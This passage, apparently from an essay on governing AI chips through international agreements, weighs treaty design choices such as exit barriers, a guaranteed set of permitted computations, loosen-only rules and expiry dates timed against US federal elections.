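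Negotiators can reduce this danger by making it hard for one member to leave but easier for the members to loosen the rules together. For chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest a basic set of permitted computations that no later rule could take away. They also describe a system in which rules can only become looser over time, though such a system could not respond to new dangers. An expiry date limits how long a mistaken rule can last, but it also gives opponents a date to campaign around. In the United States, that date will always fall within a year of a federal election, because these are held every two years.
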